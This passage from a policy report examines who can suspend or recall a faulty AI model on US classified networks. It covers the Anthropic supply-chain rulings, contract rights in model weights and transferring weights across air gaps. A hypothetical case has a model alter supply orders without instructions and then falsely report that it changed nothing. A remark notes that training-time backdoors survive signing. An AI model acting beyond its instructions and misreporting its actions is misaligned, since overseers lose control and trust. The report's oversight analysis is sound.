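Under section 3252, the Secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and notify Congress. Section 4713 normally gives the company notice and a chance to respond, but an agency can act first if the matter is urgent. A company then has 60 days from the notice to go to court (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

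These procurement laws let an agency refuse a supplier, but someone still has to issue the operational order to remove the product, as the chief information officer did in March. The laws also fit accidental faults poorly. If a model misleads people because of a flaw that nobody intended or noticed, there is no adversary, which section 3252 requires. It would also be a stretch to say that anyone manipulated the product to disrupt its use, which is what section 4713 covers. An authorizing official can act on the fault without having to find that the developer did anything wrong.

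### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on all of its claims except the one about the president's authority and some against particular agencies. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it notice and a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation violated section 3252 and was arbitrary.

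Her reasoning depended heavily on how little evidence the Pentagon had. Its whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, the under secretary, and the government had backed away from the memorandum's central claim, that Anthropic could access a deployed model. Nothing in the record, including the memorandum, described any less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter. He wrote that "we are very close here", which makes it hard to believe he thought the company was a saboteur.

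The ruling leaves the government ample room to act on a real danger. Lin accepted that an emergency can justify acting first and hearing objections later, but found that the government had not shown one. On a claim that agencies had imposed penalties without legal authority, she ruled in favour of those that had taken only interim measures. Suspending a model while engineers investigate is therefore much safer legally than labelling its developer a permanent security risk.

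Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argues that the court undervalued the Pentagon's operational needs and gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a reasonable argument for choosing another vendor, which the ruling allows, but a weaker one for the designation, because the restrictions were already in place when the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for classified work and praised its product.

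### The D.C. Circuit ruling and the dissent

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under section 4713 on 25 September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Rao joined him.

The main dispute was over the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that it should cover only hostile acts, since it appears beside "sabotage" and "maliciously". The majority read it neutrally, as arranging or controlling something skilfully, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court. The majority read "deny" just as broadly, as declining to grant or allow something. The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions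 were noble, but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

On that reading, the lack of a kill switch didn't help Anthropic much, because the Pentagon would eventually need new versions, which Anthropic trains. The judges also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude. Bot Mutiny reports that the judges treated any failure to give early notice as harmless, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and Hegseth rejected its arguments in June.

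The Pentagon depends in the same way on OpenAI, Google and every other frontier vendor. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", Bloomberg Government reported. If that concern were enough to justify a designation, the Pentagon could designate almost any frontier developer. Anthropic differed from the others because it refused to accept a contract term.

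Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. In passages that CCIA quotes, she concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable is a certain manipulator, not just a possible one. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same treatment. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that she argued Anthropic met the definition, but the passages CCIA quotes show that she argued the opposite.

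Her warning matters for safety as well as for business. Suppose a developer finds that its next version is dangerous and declines to deliver it, or trains a model to refuse a task the model performs unreliably. If motive is irrelevant and "deny" means declining to allow something, an agency could argue that this caution makes the developer a supply chain risk. The court did not decide such a case, and an agency might never bring one, but a cautious developer's lawyers would have to consider the possibility.

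The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Claude because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation.

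On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former Secretary of Defense and CIA director, was among those who supported the petition (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had still not decided on the petition on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. The exclusion under section 4713 stands until the court acts.

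### Does anyone have a duty to act?

All of these officials may switch off a dangerous model, but it is much harder to find a rule that requires them to. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, come close. They call for systems to be "governable", which includes "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This requires engineers to build an off switch but doesn't specify when anyone must use it. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 has a section on responsible AI headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", so the principles may also have less influence now than in 2020.

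Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is more demanding. The 2023 version requires clear procedures for trained operators to turn functions on and off. A weapon that can't complete an attack as its commander intended must break off the attack or get instructions from a person. But the directive covers weapons with autonomous functions, and most uses of frontier models on classified networks are less directly connected to firing a weapon. A model that summarizes intelligence for people who choose targets could contribute to a terrible mistake without being covered by the directive.

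Recent defence authorization acts have the same gap. The ban on DeepSeek does require removing a model, but because of who made it, regardless of how well it works. The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to develop a common way of assessing AI models, and an earlier act requires it to notify Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09. Better assessments would help officials recognize an unsafe model, but officials would still have to decide what to do about it.

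Civilian agencies have a clearer rule. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires them to stop using a high-impact AI system if they can't control its risks. The memorandum excludes AI in national security systems. A Biden administration framework from October 2024 set minimum practices for national security uses, but an agency's chief AI officer could waive them, and the Trump administration has since rewritten much of federal AI policy.

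Two general duties could still apply. An authorizing official who finds a system's risk unacceptable is supposed to deny it authorization, but the same official decides what risk is acceptable. The law of war also requires commanders to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, so a commander who knows that a model misidentifies hospitals can't simply rely on its target lists. But the commander could meet that duty by having people check every target, and leave the model running for everyone else.

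Without a firm duty to act, officials are likely to leave a faulty model on. An official who shuts down a model that a command relies on will have to explain the stopped work the same day, but may never have to explain leaving it on if the fault doesn't cause visible harm. A rule that named the responsible official and set a deadline, such as 24 hours to restrict the model or accept the risk in writing, would make it harder to do nothing.

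### An example: an hour, a day and a month

In a hypothetical case, a model helps plan supply flights on a Secret network. It runs in a commercial cloud region, inside an integrator's product that two military commands use. An intelligence agency has another copy on a Top Secret network. A planner at one command finds that the model changed two delivery orders without instructions and then reported that it had changed nothing.

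Within an hour, the planner can stop using the model and call the system owner, who can remove the model's access to the ordering database. The owner could also ask the cloud provider to stop the service, but that might cut off the other command, and the provider would probably want the instruction to come from someone with authority over both commands.

The authorizing official for the first command can, within a day, bar the model from taking actions there until further notice. The other command may have a different authorizing official, who can't act until told of the problem. Cyber Defense Command could cover both commands with one order, and the altered orders would help it justify treating the model as a threat to military data. Stopping the copy on the Top Secret network requires a decision by the intelligence agency or an emergency directive from the NSA. CISA could order civilian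 agencies to stop using a related version, but it has no authority over these three copies. The developer could only recommend a shutdown.

**Within a month**, the chief information officer could order every Pentagon component to find and remove this version, and the Secretary could overrule any that resisted. The Secretary could also try to exclude the developer under section 4713, but that would be a poor response to an accident, since the Pentagon may need the developer's help to understand what went wrong. Congress could demand a briefing, but it would be very unlikely to have passed a law by then.

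The first command might object that its flights can't wait for a replacement. Its authorizing official could then accept the remaining risk and let the model draft orders again, as long as a person checks each order before it goes out.

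## What software licences and data-rights clauses say about delivered weights

Officials who can stop a model may not have the right to keep or change it. The contract that supplied the weights determines whether the government may keep them, retrain them to remove a fault, or copy them to another network. Federal contracts apply rules written for ordinary software, which fit weights imperfectly.

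### The vendor's licence comes first

US agencies buy most software on the vendor's own terms. *12.212 Computer software* (2026), a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), requires them to acquire commercial software "under licenses customarily provided to the public", provided the licences are consistent with federal law and meet the government's needs. The government then has "only those rights specified in the license". *Part 227* of the DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR, has the same rule at section 227.7202. If the Pentagon needs a right that the ordinary licence leaves out, it must negotiate for that right and write it into the contract.

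Gaps in a licence therefore tend to hurt the government. A licence to "use" a model for two years may not allow an agency to fine-tune it, install it on a second network, or give it to another company for repair. For civilian agencies, *27.405-3 Commercial computer software* (2026) requires the contract to "specifically address" the rights to use, disclose, modify, distribute and reproduce the software. An agency that might have to fix a model without its developer needs most of these rights.

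The rules are changing, though more in numbering than in substance. Since 1 February 2026, Pentagon contracting officers have used the text in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* in place of the old DFARS Part 227. The new text keeps the rule that the licence determines the government's rights in commercial software. The rewritten FAR, in *FAR Overhaul*, moves the general rule to section 12.107 and softens it, so that the government "should", rather than "shall", have only the rights in the licence. An agency would struggle to claim a right to keep a model based on that change alone.

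OpenAI's 2025 prototype award from the Pentagon was an "other transaction", a type of agreement that the FAR and DFARS mostly don't govern. Parties to such an agreement can negotiate almost any terms about weights, so outsiders can't infer those terms from the regulations.

### When the government pays for development

For software that isn't commercial, the government's rights depend on who paid to develop it. The Pentagon's standard clause until February 2026, *252.227-7014 Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), divided those rights into three categories. Its replacement, 252.227-7989, uses the same three.

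| Who paid | The government's rights | What they would allow with a model |
|---|---|---|
| The government alone | Unlimited rights | Use it, change it and give it to anyone, for any purpose |
| Both | Government purpose rights, normally for five years, then unlimited rights | Use and change it freely within the government, and share it with contractors for government work |
| The developer alone | Restricted rights | Run it on one computer at a time, make backups and modify it |

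The licence is "irrevocable" in all three cases, so a developer can't recall the software even after the contract ends.

The rules on restricted rights are dated. Unless the contract allows more, the government may use the program on only one terminal or processor. A frontier model runs on many chips and serves many people at once, so the Pentagon would have to negotiate broader rights to get much use from it. But restricted rights are valuable for repairs, because they allow the government to let its service contractors use the software to "diagnose and correct deficiencies", as long as it notifies the developer and the contractors accept limits on disclosure. Under a commercial licence, the government can do this only if it negotiated that right.

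Frontier developers generally train their main models with private money and sell them to the public, so the commercial rule normally applies. The funding categories matter when the government pays for changes, or when a model differs so much from the public version that it may no longer count as commercial.

### Are weights software?

The regulations distinguish computer software from technical data, and neither definition was written with weights in mind. Computer software includes programs, source code, algorithms, formulae and "related material that would enable the software to be reproduced". It excludes computer databases, which are collections of "recorded data in a form capable of being processed by a computer". Technical data is recorded scientific or technical information, excluding software.

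Weights look like software because they determine what the computer does and work like the numbers in a very long formula. *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* (Evans and Conroy, 2024), by two lawyers at the firm Steptoe, seems to accept this reading. It treats the "updated parameters" that result from machine learning as a change to code, and classes training datasets as databases.

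A weights file also resembles a database, because it is a list of numbers that does nothing until another program reads it. If weights are a database of technical information, the Pentagon may have rights to them beyond those in the vendor's licence. It has standard rights in the technical data that comes with commercial products, including the right to use and modify it within the government. Its rights can be broader still for data needed to install, operate or maintain a product, a category that Evans and Conroy say the Pentagon has historically read very broadly. An agency could argue that a model cannot operate without its weights, and that it may therefore keep them after the licence expires.

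Weights could also be neither software nor technical data. The Pentagon's rules typically grant rights only in those two categories, so a database whose contents are not scientific or technical may fall outside both. The government would then have only the rights stated in the contract.

The strongest reading seems to be that weights are software. Vendors license models as software, and it would be odd to treat the working part of a product as data about the product. But the definitions are open to dispute, and a court would probably start with them. SmallGovCon's *DFARS Data Rights Provisions in Action* reports that the Court of Federal Claims, which hears many contract claims against the government, looked first to the clause's definition in a case about whether Raytheon's vendor lists were technical data. The parties can avoid most of this argument by naming the weights in the contract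 and listing what the government may do with them.

### Government variants and models tuned on secrets

A variant such as Claude Gov can still count as commercial software if it differs from the public product by only a "minor modification". The 2025 clause defines this as a change that doesn't significantly alter the software's nongovernmental function, or one "of the type customarily provided in the commercial marketplace". Developers routinely fine-tune models for business customers, so a variant trained to refuse fewer intelligence tasks probably qualifies, though a model retrained extensively to identify missile launchers might not.

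The Pentagon can also buy a variant through its commercial procedures without settling that question. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* lets contracting officers treat products from "nontraditional" defence contractors as commercial even if the products don't meet the usual definition. Nontraditional contractors are, roughly, companies that have not recently held contracts under the Pentagon's full cost-accounting rules. The data-rights rules define commercial software separately, so the parties could complete a commercial purchase and still disagree about their rights in the weights.

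Suppose a developer spends $500 million of its own on a model, and the Pentagon pays it $5 million to fine-tune the model for analysts. Under the DFARS, officials trace funding at the "lowest practicable segregable portion" of the software. If the fine-tuning sits in an add-on file, the Pentagon has a good claim to unlimited rights in that file, while the licence still covers the base model. If the fine-tuning changed the main weights, the Pentagon could argue that both sides paid for the whole model. If that argument succeeded, the Pentagon would have government purpose rights and could give the model to a rival company to repair.

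The developer would reply that the change was minor and the model is still commercial, so it doesn't matter who paid for the change. If that fails, the developer generally has to prove what it paid for, and Evans and Conroy warn that it may lack the records to show which parts of a neural network changed. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones wouldn't identify a separate part that the government had paid for if nearly every weight changed slightly. The civilian rules may be even riskier for developers, since they arguably give the government unlimited rights in delivered software after the slightest change made under a contract.

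Weights fine-tuned on classified data may contain fragments of the documents, so the agency can't send them back to a developer's uncleared office, whatever the licence says. If the licence requires the agency to "return or destroy" its copies, the agency will in practice have to destroy the tuned ones or keep them in a cleared facility. It should still keep the documents it used for tuning, because it will need them to tune a replacement.

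### Subscription, term licence or perpetual licence

The type of licence determines how long the government may use a model, but whoever holds the files determines how long it can.

| Arrangement | What remains when the contract ends | If the vendor wants the model withdrawn earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription to a hosted model | The agency loses access; the host may still have the weights | The host can stop the service, but may break its contract by doing so |
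| Term licence for delivered weights | The right to use them ends, but the files still work | The vendor can ask; the agency may normally continue until the term ends |
| Perpetual licence for delivered weights | The agency may keep using that version, usually without support or new versions | The vendor can ask; the agency may normally continue indefinitely |

A subscription makes a model easiest to withdraw, because one host can disable it for every customer. It also leaves an agency most exposed if the vendor fails or ends the service. On an isolated network, ending an agency's subscription doesn't remove the weights from the cloud provider's machines. Whether the provider may keep them for other customers depends on its agreement with the developer.

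A term licence for an air-gapped model depends on the agency's willingness to obey it, because without a built-in expiry date there is no automatic check that the licence is still valid. If an agency kept running the weights after the term, the developer could seek money but probably couldn't get a court to stop it. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, a copyright owner's only remedy for infringement by the federal government is compensation through the Court of Federal Claims. The developer would also have to show that copyright protects weights, which is uncertain because a training process, rather than a human author, produces the numbers.

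Perpetual licences protect an agency from losing a model it depends on, but they don't oblige anyone to keep the model safe. If the model turns out to be faulty, the right to keep running it forever is worth much less than a right to receive a corrected version. A perpetual licence is not necessarily irrevocable, so the vendor may be able to end it if the agency breaks its terms.

The DFARS suggests compromises for privately developed software, such as priced options, contractor support, and escrow, in which a third party holds material and releases it when agreed events occur. An escrow agreement for a model could cover an older version or the tools needed for retraining. Either would help if the developer went out of business, but the government would still need skilled people and a great deal of computing power to retrain a frontier model.

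### Can a vendor suspend or recall a model?

Commercial AI terms often let the vendor suspend a customer who breaks the rules, but a federal contract removes much of that power. Under FAR 52.212-4, the standard clause for commercial purchases, the contractor must "proceed diligently with performance" until any dispute under the contract is resolved. The clause's disputes paragraph also takes priority over the software licence if the two conflict.

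The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for use across the government, has long used a more explicit version that bars suppliers from unilaterally revoking or suspending the government's rights unless the contract allows it. A supplier that believes an agency has broken the licence must make a legal claim and keep performing in the meantime. A supplier can sometimes stop work after a serious breach by the government, but if a court later decides the breach wasn't serious enough, the supplier is in default.

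OpenAI has said it could end its Pentagon agreement if the government broke the terms. That right would be strong if the agreement grants it expressly, but much weaker under the standard clause.

These duties bind the prime contractor. A developer that supplies a model through an integrator has a private contract with the integrator, and the terms of that contract may not match what the integrator has promised the government. In the Anthropic case, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, it was the Pentagon's platform partners that had agreed to the company's usage policy. If a developer suspends an integrator under such a policy, the integrator may still owe the Pentagon a working product.

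None of the standard clauses gives a vendor the right to withdraw a model because it has found a dangerous fault, so the vendor can only warn the government and ask it to remove the model. The parties could, for example, add a recall clause that lets the vendor suspend a named version after written notice, requires the vendor to supply an earlier version or a replacement, and lets an authorizing official keep the model running by accepting the risk in writing.

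The government has far more freedom than the contractor. It can stop using a model without ending the contract, or terminate all or part of the contract "for its sole convenience", paying for the work done and reasonable costs that result from the termination. The contractor has no equivalent right to terminate for convenience. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026) reports that after the president's order in February 2026, GSA ended its government-wide agreement with Anthropic and removed the company from its main list of pre-negotiated contracts.

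Termination is usually a poor first response to a safety fault, because it may also end the vendor's duty to help. The agency would do better to suspend use and demand a corrected model. The standard clause allows the agency to require repair or replacement of products that don't conform to the contract, and the rewritten FAR encourages agencies to use commercial warranties for the same purpose. But a model conforms unless it fails a standard set in the contract. If the contract requires only "a large language model" with a certain uptime, a model that deceives its users may still meet every requirement. The government would have a much better claim if the contract limited how often the model may misreport its own actions and included an agreed test.

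### The "any lawful use" term

Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". The Pentagon had already demanded this of Anthropic in the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, when it sought a provision allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

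According to Taft, the Pentagon's position is that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose under its own policies. A military can't easily plan an operation if a supplier might object halfway through. The case against an "any lawful use" term is that a lawful use may still be beyond what the model can do reliably. Anthropic's policy excluded, in its words, "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". A developer that accepts the term can still advise the Pentagon that a model isn't ready for a task, but can't make that advice a condition of the licence.

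The term is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's software rules, which bar contracting officers from requiring vendors to give up rights in commercial software except by mutual agreement. The Pentagon can argue that companies don't have to sell to it and that those that sign have agreed to the term. That argument is weaker if every Pentagon AI contract must contain the same term.

An "any lawful use" clause does not set how long the government may keep a model. An agency with a one-year licence may use the model for any lawful purpose during that year, but the clause gives it no right to use the model afterwards. The clause also does not require the developer to train a new version, and it does not prevent an official from switching off the old one.

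### GSA's proposed clause and the OMB memo

GSA drafted similar language for its own contracts and then narrowed it. GSA's March 2026 draft, *552.239-7001 Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have licensed the government to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. After industry objected, GSA published a revised version on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the revised licence would cover only the purposes and work defined in the contract. The contractor would keep ownership of the model and wouldn't have to disclose its weights. The clause was still a proposal when the comment period closed on 3 August.

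The revised clause would apply to GSA contracts under which a language model processes government data, with exceptions for incidental uses and common commercial products. It could also matter to the Pentagon, because the DFARS software rules don't cover software bought through GSA schedule contracts. The clause distinguishes the model's developer, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it, and the provider that delivers the finished service, and it has a companion clause for each. That would help with a recall, because each company's role would be set out in the contract.

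Its provision on removal costs is narrower. A contractor would pay reasonable decommissioning costs only if the government gave it specific written notice that the model violated the "Unbiased AI Principles", the contractor failed to fix the problem, and the government terminated the contract for that reason. The principles come from a 2025 executive order against ideological bias in AI, but they also require a model to be "truthful" and to "acknowledge uncertainty", so an agency could try to use the provision against a model that deceives its users. The provision would be much harder to use against a model that is honest but helps an intruder.

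GSA's March draft took its definition of "American AI Systems" from M-25-22, a memorandum on buying AI that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memorandum tells agencies to avoid dependence on a single vendor and to settle rights in data and software before they sign. Both steps would help an agency that may need to replace a model, but the memorandum excludes AI bought for national security systems. Officials buying AI for a classified network get those protections only if they negotiate them into the contract.

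## Moving new weights and patches across the air gap

A contract may entitle the government to a corrected model, but the old one keeps running on a classified network until someone brings the new files in. Copying the files is usually quick. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each fills 1 terabyte, which a common network link can move in a little over two hours. The checks and approvals probably take much longer, and they are harder for a model than for other software because nobody can tell what a model will do by looking at its weights.

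### From the low side to the staging area

The details vary between networks, but a careful transfer goes roughly like this:

1. On the low side, the developer or cloud provider packages the weights with the settings and serving software they need.
2. The sender computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs the hashes with a secret key.
3. Staff scan the package for malware and check that it contains only the expected types of file.
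4. An official responsible for the classified network approves the transfer.
5. The files cross through a data diode or a cross-domain solution, or a courier carries them on a drive.
6. On the high side, staff compute the hashes again and check the signature.
7. They put the files in a staging area, separate from working systems, where evaluators can test the model.

Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* describes a similar process for a portable version of its air-gapped cloud. An administrator downloads the update to a connected laptop, checks Google's signature and copies the files to a USB drive. Inside the air gap, the administrator checks the signature again before unpacking the files, then confirms the version number. The upgrade command loads the files into an internal registry and updates the system's components in sequence, including its operating systems and network switch.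 The package also includes a signed inventory of its software components, which reviewers can compare with lists of known flaws.

These instructions cover the machine's software and firmware, but Google may deliver new Gemini weights differently. Gemini has been generally available on the air-gapped cloud since August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025).

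### What a hash and a signature prove

If the hashes computed on the high and low sides match, the file almost certainly arrived undamaged. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* allows either SHA-256 or MD5 hashes for the full-size version of the company's air-gapped cloud. SHA-256 is the better choice because researchers showed in 2004 that two different files can have the same MD5 hash, which makes MD5 useful for detecting accidental damage but not deliberate tampering.

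A matching hash doesn't prove where a file came from, because anyone who replaced the file could have replaced the hash as well. The developer can show the file's origin by signing the file with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The high side should get the public key separately and in advance, since a key that arrives on the same drive as the files proves very little.

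A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since someone with the private key signed it, but not that the model is safe. If an attacker planted a hidden behaviour during training, the developer would unknowingly sign the compromised model, and the signature would still be valid. The faulty model that officials want to replace probably has a valid signature too, so staff have to confirm that they are installing the right version.

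The developer's signature also no longer matches the files once anyone changes the weights, for example when an integrator compresses a model to fit the available chips or an agency fine-tunes it. Whoever makes the change has to sign the new files and keep a record linking them to the developer's original. Without that record, a later warning about "version 4.2" might not reach an agency whose copy has a different name and hash.

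### How a data diode works

A data diode is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. AWS's *What is a Cross-Domain Solution?* describes a common design, a single strand of optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The high side has only the receiver, so it can't send anything back through the fibre, even if an attacker has taken over every computer there. A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but it does so with software that an attacker might change.

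Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, use two classic security models to explain why a data diode protects in only one direction. Under the Bell-LaPadula model, secrets are safe if information can't leave the system that holds them, and a diode pointing into a classified network meets that condition. Under the Biba model, a trusted system is safe from less trusted ones if it can't receive information from them. The same diode fails that condition because its purpose is to let information in. It can therefore stop a bad AI model from sending secrets to the internet, but it can't keep one from being brought in.

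A diode also blocks the confirmations normally used to make sure that data arrives. On the internet, the receiving computer usually confirms each batch of data, and the sender resends whatever goes missing. Software that needs these confirmations can work through a proxy, which sends them itself and passes the data over the one-way link. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes this approach for industrial control systems. The proxy's confirmations show only that the data reached the proxy, not that it reached the other side.

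Story, of Clark University, and den Besten, of the Dutch Ministry of Defence, measured how much data is lost in transfers through a diode. They built one from about $70 of fibre-optic equipment (commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000) and repeatedly sent random data through it in batches of 1 gigabit. In their main tests on Linux, 99.99% of the lost packets were lost because the receiving program processed them too slowly, and losses often came in clusters. With netcat, a basic program with no protection against loss, only 93.89% of batches arrived intact.

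A terabyte is 8,000 such batches. If each batch had a 99.99% chance of arriving intact, and failures were independent, the chance of receiving the whole terabyte intact would be about 45% (0.9999^8,000).

The simplest remedy is to send everything twice, though this doubles the transfer time. Under the same assumptions, both copies of a given batch would fail only once in 100 million attempts, and the chance of receiving a complete terabyte would rise to about 99.99%. Because losses cluster, the second copy should follow some time after the first. Story and den Besten's program, pydiode, sends data in groups of 100 packets and then repeats each group, so it can recover from the loss of up to 100 packets in a row.

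Error-correcting codes give similar protection with much less extra data. Suppose a sender transmits the numbers 3 and 5, along with their sum, 8. If the 5 goes missing, the receiver can recover it by subtracting 3 from 8. Real codes protect many packets at once. *Grokya* (2016) notes that the same technique lets a player read a scratched DVD and lets a distant space probe send data to Earth. Lidi, one of the programs Story and den Besten tested, adds 2% of repair data by default. That would add less than three minutes to a transfer of just over two hours, although they had to change lidi's default settings to make the program reliable.

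If too much data goes missing, the final hash won't match. Someone on the high side then has to contact the low side, perhaps by phone, and ask for the files again. Splitting a model into many smaller files, each with its own hash, means only the damaged ones have to be resent.

### What a cross-domain solution adds

A cross-domain solution is an approved system that checks data before moving it between networks of different classification. Some designs include a diode, while others use a guard, a hardened server with a separate connection to each network that can pass data both ways. A guard could send back confirmation that a model had arrived, but it also opens a path by which secrets might leave.

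SealingTech's *Building Cybersecurity for Multi-Domain Operations* says that data is inspected by several filters on one network's side and then by more on the other's. *Cross-Domain Solutions 101*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which builds these systems, says the filters enforce rules on what may be released and reduce the risk of attack from content hidden in a file.

An NSA office, described in NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, sets the requirements for cross-domain solutions that protect US classified information. These requirements, called "Raise the Bar", cover how companies design, test, install and run the systems. Adam (2024), in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Pentagon briefing, explains that the office updates the requirements every year and keeps a "baseline" list of approved products. A product must be on the list before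 anyone can deploy it on the Pentagon's classified networks, though connections to Top Secret networks may go through a different approval process.

Before a project can use a product on the list, it has to show that it needs a cross-domain solution, then design and document the installation, then pass tests and a risk assessment at the site. After that, the system needs regular patches and a new accreditation every year. More than one authorizing official may have to agree, because the system connects networks that different people are responsible for.

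The security manual of New Zealand's signals intelligence agency (GCSB, 2025) calls for a high-assurance diode on one-way links that involve a network classified Confidential or above.

A model update is easiest when officials have already approved a route for large files of that type. Without one, the work is much slower. Changes to a product on the list need laboratory testing, and Adam estimates that building a new cross-domain solution takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. According to AFRL's *X-ARBITOR*, even a finished product from the Air Force laboratory went through "months" of assessment before it joined the list. An agency that plans to run a frontier model should find out before the first installation whether its transfer system can handle a terabyte of weights, so that it doesn't have to start this process after finding a dangerous fault.

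### Why weights are hard to inspect

Many filters suit files whose meaning people can check. A filter can search a document for classification markings, remove a macro (a small program inside it), or convert the pages into a safer format. SealingTech also describes a filter that checks structured text against a template and one that removes very high or low sounds from audio.

Weights offer nothing comparable. A filter can't search them for a tendency to deceive, because no single number contains it. It also can't safely clean the file by rewriting parts of it, because that would change the model and break the signature. A human reviewer reading one number per second would need about 32,000 years to read a trillion weights, and still wouldn't know how the model behaves.

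Reviewers can, however, check the file that holds the weights. PyTorch, which many developers use to train models, has long saved them in a format called pickle, which can include instructions that run when someone opens the file. Newer versions of PyTorch restrict this by default. Safetensors, a format from the AI company Hugging Face, is safer because it holds only a header and the weights. The header lists each block of weights with its name, size and position in the file. A filter can confirm that the blocks match the list and that the file contains nothing else.

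A safer file format protects the computer that loads the model, but it doesn't make the model's answers safer. The package may also include ordinary code, especially if the new model has a different design and needs new serving software. Reviewers should scan that code as they would any other program. For the weights, the official who approves the transfer relies mostly on who signed them and on later tests in the staging area.

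Filters can't clear a model tuned on secret documents for return to a lower-classification network either, because they can't verify that its weights don't contain secrets.

### Carrying a model on a drive

Staff can also copy the files onto a disc or drive and walk them across. DISA long relied on this method for software. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) describes "cumbersome" transfers that involved burning CDs by hand. In June 2025, DISA announced that it had approval to move software from level 5 to level 6 through an AWS cross-domain solution instead. The change matters even more for models, since a terabyte would fill more than 1,400 CDs.

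A modern drive can hold a whole model, and carrying it across is fast enough for most purposes. The main worry is malware. In 2008 a flash drive infected the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military temporarily banned such drives. Today, usually only designated staff, often called data transfer agents, can copy files to or from removable media on US classified systems. Security rules also tend to treat a drive as Secret once someone has connected it to a Secret system, so staff can't simply take it back to an unclassified system for the next delivery.

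The developer's own concern is theft, because anyone who stole the drive could run the model. Encrypting the files and sending the decryption key separately would reduce that risk, as would guarding the drive. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes an April 2026 Vox article about Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists work on nuclear weapons. According to the article, an OpenAI representative arrived there in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases.

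The briefcases may not have crossed an air gap. They were bound for Venado, a supercomputer that moved to a secure network in August, according to Vox. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado after the machine's move to a classified network "earlier this year". If both accounts are right, Venado may have joined the network with the weights already installed. That would avoid one difficult transfer, but every later version of the model has to come in another way. The move also cut off some scientific projects that had been using the machine.

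### How files reach the Secret and Top Secret clouds

An agency that uses a model as a cloud service normally leaves the transfer to the provider. AWS doesn't let customers put hardware in its data centres, so an agency couldn't install its own transfer equipment there.

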